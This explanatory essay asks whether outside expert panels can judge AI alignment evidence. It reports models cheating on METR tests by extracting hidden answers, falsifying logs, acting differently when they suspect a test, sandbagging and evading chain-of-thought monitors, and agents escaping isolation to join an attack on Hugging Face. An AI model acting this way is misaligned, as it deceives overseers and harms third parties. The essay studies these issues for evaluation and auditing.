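Counting the specialists who support a claim can overstate the evidence for it, because people copy one another. If you think a model is as likely to be safe as not, and a specialist who is right 80 per cent of the time says it is safe, the chance that it is safe rises to 80 per cent. If a second specialist with the same record checks independently and agrees, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if the second specialist would have agreed whether or not the model was safe, the chance stays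 at 80 per cent. When a panel hears seventeen briefers who all rely on the same developer's test, their agreement is much closer to one independent opinion than to seventeen.

Goldman thought track records were the most promising guide for novices. A novice can't follow the calculation behind an eclipse prediction but can see whether the eclipse happens. The argument and credentials in Weber's 1996 paper could have impressed a novice, and only Weber's track record gave reason to doubt him. Track records are harder to use in alignment because the most important predictions are about systems that don't exist yet.

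### Generalist forecasters and AI experts

The nearest thing to a direct contest between generalists and specialists on AI risk is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions. It included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events of many kinds. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

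Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the participants also made short-term ones. When the institute checked 38 of these in 2025, the superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well overall. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the generalist superforecasters more than the experts. When they estimated how soon AI would reach certain scores on four standard tests, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what actually happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. In 2026 the institute reported that experts were still underestimating AI progress, so a panel that deferred to them would also have been wrong, but by less than the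 superforecasters.

Superforecasters are good at assigning probabilities, often by asking how frequently similar things have happened. This method works badly when a technology is improving unusually fast. JASON's members are better at working through a technical argument, a skill the tournament didn't test separately.

The institute's 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, is closer to how JASON works. In it, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed the subject at length. All of the concerned participants were experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither group changed its estimate much.

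The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best of these to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

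This is discouraging for anyone who hopes long arguments will get generalists and specialists to agree on AI risk as a whole. But JASON would not normally accept such a broad question. It would do better with a narrower one, such as "Does this experiment show that the model behaves differently when it is being watched?", because a good argument about the experiment might settle it.

### AI researchers can be outsiders too

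Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that adding professors of AI to the panel would help less than a sponsor might hope. Field asked 111 AI experts about their views on AI safety and whether they knew some of its basic ideas. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for the tendency towards self-protection and acquiring resources that Stuart Russell described in the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors.

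People can understand the idea without knowing its name, so the figure may exaggerate how little the experts knew. Most of them did take the subject seriously, and 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. They might worry more if they knew more, but it is just as possible that they haven't read about the subject because they aren't worried. Either way, a sponsor who wants specialists on the panel should ask candidates what they have worked on, because many AI experts would be learning about alignment from the same briefings as the physicists.

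## What makes alignment evidence hard for an outsider to judge?

An able outsider can check much of the statistical analysis behind alignment evidence, and outsiders have already found weaknesses in it. Interpreting the results is harder. A well-known score may depend on a decision about what counts as cheating, and a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Developers may also release new models before a panel can publish its views on the old ones.

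### One model, three scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon does not measure alignment, but a model that pursues the wrong goal can do more damage if it can work alone for longer.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how it scores such attempts:

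| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| are left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

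The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that a model usually gets eight attempts at each task, and that METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, and the model's time horizon is h, its chance of success p follows from

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task eight times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR leaves those attempts out, and 75 per cent if cheating counts as success. If this task alone decided the horizon and β were 1, the three answers would be 5.3, 16 and 48 hours. With a flatter curve, at β = 0.6, they would be 2.6, 16 and 100 hours.

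A good statistician could find several problems here without knowing anything about AI. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) lists 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task and depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Leaving out the cheating attempts also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

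Better performance on easy tasks can also lower a model's time horizon. METR showed that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so the curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

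People outside METR have also analysed its time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. JASON's members could do this kind of work well.

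Deciding what counts as cheating takes knowledge of the tests. Someone has to compare what the model did with the instructions and decide whether it found a clever shortcut or broke a rule. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may be due to the tests. The best scoring rule also depends on the question being asked. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what a misaligned model could do might give the model some credit for extracting a hidden answer.

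Opus 4.6 is another example. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's time horizon drops by 40 per cent, to about 7 hours. A statistician would suspect that the model had seen the public tasks in training. METR traced almost all of the drop to a few tasks that involve optimising AI software, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere, and concluded that the scores were probably genuine. But METR also asked Anthropic whether the model had been trained on those tasks, and had to take the company's word that it hadn't.

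METR based its judgment that Sol could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on any of the three estimates. A panel that spent its time on those estimates would have missed the evidence that mattered most to METR's judgment.

### When the model recognises the test

JASON warned in 2010 that security metrics miss attacks nobody has seen. Alignment tests have the further problem that the model may notice them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. If they then behave differently, the results are a poor guide to their behavior in ordinary use.

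A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provides one of the clearest measurements of how often a model writes that it might be in an alignment test. The study examined experimental versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training that improved its skills, before any safety training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI returned to those results in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. At the start of the stage, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of its attempts at these tests. By the end it did so in 20.6 per cent, although this training had included no alignment tests. In tests of ordinary skills, the figure stayed at zero.

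This happens outside OpenAI too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes a similar rise in an open model during reinforcement learning, after an earlier stage of training had sharply reduced such remarks. The rate can also change quickly from one version to the next. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time in some alignment tests, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

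A model that behaves well in a test may therefore be pursuing what its developers intend, or it may be behaving well because it thinks somebody is watching. The shop's chatbot, for example, follows the refund policy whenever the supervisor is reading.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model which never notices tests would misbehave in a fifth of them. Such a model would pass 20 tests in a row about once in 87 tries. If the model does pass all 20, the chance that it is misaligned drops to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose half of all misaligned models recognise every test and behave well in it. After 20 passes the chance of misalignment is still about 5 per cent, and a thousand more passes would leave it there. Any physicist can follow this calculation, but nobody has a good estimate of what share of misaligned models would recognise every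 test and behave well in it.

Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. CNAS reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with tests. *SayDo* (2026) studied models that control robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24 per cent of the time when it had written that it suspected a test, and 39 per cent when it hadn't. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obviously dangerous request might prompt both suspicion and caution. The study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model suspected a test and thought that the right answer might be to refuse, but then guessed that it was expected to obey, and did.

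It is also unclear whether models recognise the test itself or only the format in which test questions usually come. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines this question in 37 open models and argues that claims about safety can mislead unless researchers say which kind of awareness they measured.

Specialists sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from the one an outsider would expect. METR found Sol's bad behaviour partly reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. That suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could be more worried about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

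A physicist could fairly object to relying on behaviour alone, because if bad behaviour is reassuring and good behaviour is worrying, no result can count against the worry. But researchers can design experiments that help to separate the two explanations. In one version of an experiment, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told a model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release, and in a second version they told it that scoring below that threshold would. The model's reasoning about being in a test increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. An experimental scientist from another field could criticise a comparison like this, or suggest a better one.

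### Reading the model's reasoning

Researchers can also look for a model's motives in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. A model that behaves well only because it expects an inspection may write that down.

Newcomers can easily misread this reasoning. During o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever might be checking or grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after a lot of reading by hand, and a newcomer searching for "test" would have missed them. Specialists can misread it too. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes mistakenly attributed its tests to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that the model uses "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing.

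Reasoning about being checked or rewarded can also disappear from the text a model writes. In one test, a model records values that exceed a limit and has the chance to falsify the log. The experimental o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of attempts, and in 54.9 per cent it reasoned about how somebody might check or reward its answer. The released model misbehaved in 0.7 per cent and reasoned this way in 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote that they could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to leave its other reasons out of the text.

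Chains of thought may be becoming less useful as evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's fuller report on the model called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as The Stack noted. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it tends to do.

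OpenAI also wrote that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. An outsider has to consider these two findings together. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and received 80 flags, and Astra received 40, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught only 40 per cent of the time. The second explanation seems less likely if the monitors also examine the model's actions, but a panel would need to know how much the flags depend on the chain of thought.

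### Results that age during the study

JASON's 2010 report came out about 4.7 months after the last briefing. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow between the briefings and the report by a factor of

2^(4.7 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.3

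The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower average since 2019, with a doubling every seven months. At that rate, growth over the same 4.7 months would be about 1.6 times.

Both figures describe tasks that a computer can mark, and models may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR's newer tests also show that models are weak at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported.

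A panel that followed JASON's 2010 calendar in 2026 could have missed a lot of evidence. At the briefings from 28 to 30 June, speakers could have discussed METR's results on Sol, which came out on 26 June. Astra appeared on 3 September, with OpenAI's warning about monitoring. On 5 November METR published an investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The panel would have published its report on 19 November. The next day, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results, which included longer and more open-ended tasks.

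The scores and rankings in such a report would go out of date first. Its criticisms of method would stay relevant longer, since neither Fithian's point about tenfold jumps nor the problem that good behaviour has two explanations depends on which model is currently the best.

A panel's approval of a method can become outdated much sooner than its criticism. A panel that found that Sonnet 4 rarely noticed certain tests could reasonably have approved them, but relying on that approval for Sonnet 4.5 would have been unsafe. A panel that endorsed chain-of-thought monitoring based on evidence from Sol would have had to reconsider ten weeks later. Any approval should therefore name the model it applies to.

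### Why the published evidence is a selection

Developers know what safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it performed in internal tests, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they keep much of this private. They often have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security, but an outsider who reads about one successful test can't tell whether the developer ran five others that went badly.

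Outside testing only partly solves this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication. METR wrote that it understood the review as a check for confidential material and that it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed the same approval.

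METR's investigation of Anthropic had a similar limit. In his blog post on self-improving AI, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the published version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Selective disclosure also affects critics. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had released less than OpenAI and Google had.

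### Does a young field leave less to learn?

There is some truth in the reply that alignment has so little settled theory that an outsider can catch up quickly. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem, and the people who reanalysed METR's data needed statistics, not alignment theory. Specialists are also wrong fairly often. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research so much. JASON's 2010 criticism of cybersecurity experiments is also useful experience.

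But agreed theory also helps outsiders, because it lets them reject a claim without knowing every detail behind it. JASON could call proposed uses of high-frequency gravitational waves "fundamentally wrong" because physicists agree on how such waves work. For example, general relativity gives the power that a spinning rod emits as gravitational waves:

P = (32/5) × (G/c⁵) × I² × ω⁶

Here I is the rod's moment of inertia, ω is its rotation speed, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. In SI units, G/c⁵ is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. A 490-tonne steel beam, 20 metres long and turning four and a half times a second, would emit about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ watts. Better engineering won't make that a useful transmitter, and a physicist can tell this without knowing who proposed the machine or how they plan to build it.

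When several models fit the same data, physicists can often use theory to rule some out, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four statistical models that fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts. No agreed theory predicts how time horizons should grow, so a panel would have to choose between the models by judgement, as would specialists. Bengio and colleagues explain that computer scientists can't yet give the kind of quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often require.

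Alignment researchers have little theory, so they depend more on particular facts, such as how METR words its tasks, how a model uses the word "Redwood", or which tests Sonnet 4.5 recognises. JASON learned back-propagation from two textbooks, but these facts change with each new model, and people who work with the models every day learn them first. An outsider may therefore need only a few weeks to find a flaw in an alignment experiment, but much longer to judge whether a model that passed it is aligned, which even specialists can't yet do reliably.

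## What access to models would such reviewers need?

A customer's level of access is sometimes enough for reviewers to show that a model misbehaves. To support a claim that the model is aligned, they would also need to see how it behaves without its safeguards, how its developer trained it and what it has done in real use. No experiment so far has shown that even this would be enough.

Access can be roughly ordered into levels, from what anyone can read to what only employees normally see. The example of the shop's chatbot, which promised refunds to get five-star ratings, shows what each level adds.

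| Access | What reviewers could test |
|---|---|
| 1. Published reports | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from the evidence it published |
| 2. Ordinary queries | Whether the chatbot promises unapproved refunds to people who pose as customers |
| 3. Queries with the safeguards off and the reasoning visible | Whether the chatbot itself behaves well or a filter catches its bad answers, and what reasons it writes down |
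| 4. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further | Whether it can do things it seems unable to do |
| 5. Weights and internal activity | Whether it distinguishes supervisors from customers internally |
| 6. Training data and earlier versions | Whether training rewarded the false promises, and when they began |
| 7. Internal logs, incident records and staff interviews | What it did when nobody was testing it |

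Reviewers can have a high level of access to a model without having the lower levels. In August 2026, outside investigators read more than a thousand internal records of an OpenAI model's behaviour but could not query the model.

### Checking the developer's argument

Reviewers can do a good deal with limited access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the full report, including five passages missing from the public version. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

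METR rated 15 of the report's claims and found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight. It still agreed outright with nine of the claims and mostly agreed with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. That claim is important because a model that could hide its goals would probably pass the tests anyway.

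Several of METR's criticisms needed no secret information, including two that a physicist could have raised. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees to judge the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, and METR did not trust the survey to catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic also never said how much misbehaviour in its tests would have pointed to dangerous goals.

The five hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but some of the private answers changed its ratings. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first thought the report gave too little detail about this. Anthropic then explained privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. It also shared further results, and METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor.

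In another answer, Anthropic said that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had faults in its method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This left METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

Written questions take little effort, and JASON already does something similar with its briefers. But readers have to trust both the answers and METR's reaction to them. METR was also reviewing the case that Anthropic chose to make. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public, but it became available only after the release.

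### Are queries enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot do their job through queries alone. Auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, study its internal workings and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how developers had built and tested the system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a milder view. It called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and noted that queries work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. It left open when auditors need more than that.

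Auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it, have since provided some evidence. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in March 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One made the model flatter every user, for example, and another gave it a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each flaw and then two to train the model not to confess it, which gave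 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, many times over | 53.2% |
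| The model must begin its answers with chosen words, many times over | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, since they only involve inputs and outputs. But an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so a developer would have to grant special access, which puts them on the third rung. One flawed model gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone. When it made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test. The investigator then found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this flaw.

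The white-box tool at the bottom of the table is simple to describe. While a model works, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded these lists for honest and dishonest answers to get an average difference, v. They then added it to the model's activity as it wrote:

h′ = h + v

This should have made the model more honest, but the model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Other white-box tools did better. On the models easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

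These results weaken the 2024 argument for white-box access, but they don't refute it, because the investigator used its tools badly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. A white-box tool picked out internal activity related to the format of programming tests. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A physicist new to the subject might well do the same. Petri's summaries helped the investigator find a model that gave in to users who were wrong, but with the summaries it questioned the models only about a third as often as it did without them. A panel that starts with a developer's briefings could also ask fewer questions of its own.

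In another game, black-box methods failed badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours and could question the models and look at some of their internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

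More time might not have helped them. A JASON study gets perhaps three times as many hours, but Taylor and colleagues tried more methods after they knew the answers and found no strong evidence that these would have won the game.

Fine-tuning was still valuable. Every sandbagging model showed its full ability after training on a single correct example of a task. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Reviewers who can fine-tune a model can therefore test whether it lacks an ability much better than whether it was sandbagging. METR criticised Anthropic for not using strong methods such as fine-tuning when it judged how well Opus 4.6 could disguise its reasoning.

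### What a planted flaw can show

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can measure how often a method fails because they know the right answer. They can't do this with a flaw that arose by itself. However, it is hard to tell how far measurements from planted flaws apply to real models.

In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although the 14 flaws were the same. Nobody knows which kind is closer to how a frontier model might become misaligned. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on one behaviour changes only a small part of a model. Taylor and colleagues suspect that theirs may be harder to find than accidental ones, because a model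 trained directly to underperform never has to write down a plan to do so. The success rate in a real audit could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies.

Most auditing games also leave out innocent models. AuditBench's investigator always had a flaw to find, and Marks's teams had no innocent models to rule out. A panel examining a real model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Suppose a method catches 80 per cent of flawed models and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of sound ones. If half of all models are flawed, an accusation is right 80 per cent of the time. If one model in twenty is flawed, it is right only about 17 per cent of the time:

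(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

A sponsor could still ask a panel to play such a game, with some models that have no planted flaws, before trusting it to review a frontier model. If the panel did poorly, the sponsor would have a good reason to ignore its verdict on the frontier model. Doing well would show that the panel can find flaws like the planted ones.

### Training data and earlier versions

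Some claims concern a model's history, which reviewers cannot verify by querying the model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it listed the assumptions behind its risk assessment and the assurances OpenAI had given about them. One assumption was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. METR had only OpenAI's word for this, and if it were false, the model's good results would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers who could inspect the training tasks and how the developer scored them could at least look for such encouragement.

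Copies of a model from earlier in its training let reviewers see when a behaviour began. Researchers compared copies of o3 from different stages and found that it wrote more often about being in a test as training went on. From the final model alone, they would have learned just that it wrote about being tested.

Developers also often argue that a model is safe by comparing it with an earlier version. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it was so similar to Opus 4.5. After Anthropic told METR privately how the scale and training had changed, METR concluded that the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted to see experiments in which similar changes had left a model's alignment much the same. A panel could ask for such experiments without knowing much about AI, but only if someone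 told it what had changed.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Evidence from reviews with the deepest access is rare. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises.

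For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's investigators had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

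OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, and the investigators' conclusions would have been weaker without further visits. The company had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't show how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out of it. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, and on the third visit provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name.

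They also tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. If 3 per cent of messages came from missing agents, the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A JASON member could design a check like this in a few minutes, and it reduces the need to trust the host.

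The investigators couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change the instructions to see whether the agents would still have joined.

The agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI published its own technical report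 after working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

The amount of text was also a problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, each about three-quarters of a word. If the average was two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts contain about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

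The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in at least one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A panel of generalists would depend on such summaries at least as much, and would probably be worse at spotting a misleading one.

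### Who decides what reviewers may publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated on the first page that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A statement like this is a useful minimum for any panel, because readers can then tell whether the published reasoning is complete.

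The terms were better in an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in previous evaluations, and let it test internal models with the chain of thought visible. According to METR, the companies could approve which private evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

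These arrangements and the newer promises are all voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that has no legal force but provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee at each firm.

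The titles "evaluator" and "auditor" reveal little about a reviewer's access. An auditor may be on the first rung, reading a company's policies, or on the seventh, able to search its incident logs. It also matters who chooses the auditors and who can dismiss them. Even a right to outside review may go unused. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August risk report but had not.

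An evaluator who worked at the company all year would know which records exist and whom to ask, which is hard to learn on short visits. The Hugging Face investigators improved their report each time they returned. An embedded evaluator would also keep up with the field, whereas Harry Collins found he could not once he stopped going to the physicists' meetings. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Without such logs, an embedded evaluator would depend on colleagues to mention what had gone wrong.

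### Why a clearance doesn't open a company's model

JASON's clearances cover only the government's secrets. To give a panel access to a frontier model's weights and training records, the government would have to ask the company, negotiate access in a contract, or find a law that compels the company to provide it. The members' clearances may reassure the company but don't oblige it to agree.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how limited even a powerful customer's access can be. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Newsmax's *WH Workshops Plan to Bring Back Anthropic* (2026), citing Axios, says that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model anyway, under older terms of service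 that limited what the model could do and kept the agency from the latest updates. These limits applied even though the NSA has many people with clearances.

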